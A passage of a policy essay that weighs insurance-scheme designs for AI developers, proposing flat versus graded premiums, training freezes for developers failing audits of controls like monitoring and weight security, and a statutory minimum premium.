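A pass-fail test with a flat premium is the weakest of the three options. It gives A and B no reason to improve, and the state collects nothing from C even if it rescues C's victims. It would make sense only temporarily, while officials learned to tell developers' risks apart. A graded premium alone deals with C better, but its accuracy depends on audits that can't yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and it lets a rich developer pay to go without basic protections.

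The combination is stronger if failing the test restricts what a developer can do instead of ending its cover. Officials could require a short list of controls that auditors can verify, such as monitoring, containment and weight security. If C failed, it would stay in the scheme, pay the highest premium and submit to inspection, but it couldn't start a new training run or release a new model until it passed. This is similar to the freeze suggested earlier for a developer that fails mid-term. Officials would find it easier to enforce than a withdrawal of cover.

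Officials could first base the premium on things they can count, such as computing power and the number of users, with a discount for verified controls. As audits improved, they could move to a few wide bands based on estimated risk. If estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, bands of under $20 million, $20 million to $100 million and above $100 million would sort A, B and C correctly. Premiums would still jump at each boundary, as they do at the steps in the flood discounts, but a developer that fell just short would pay more instead of losing its cover.

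Congress would have to protect the premium from later cuts. If ten years passed without an accident, developers would say that their payments were pointless, and lawmakers might cut them to nothing, as they did for most banks in 1996. A minimum rate written into the law would make that harder. The minimum should at least be noticeably higher for C's owners than for A's, because if everyone pays the same small sum, the premium is flat again, whatever the audits find.
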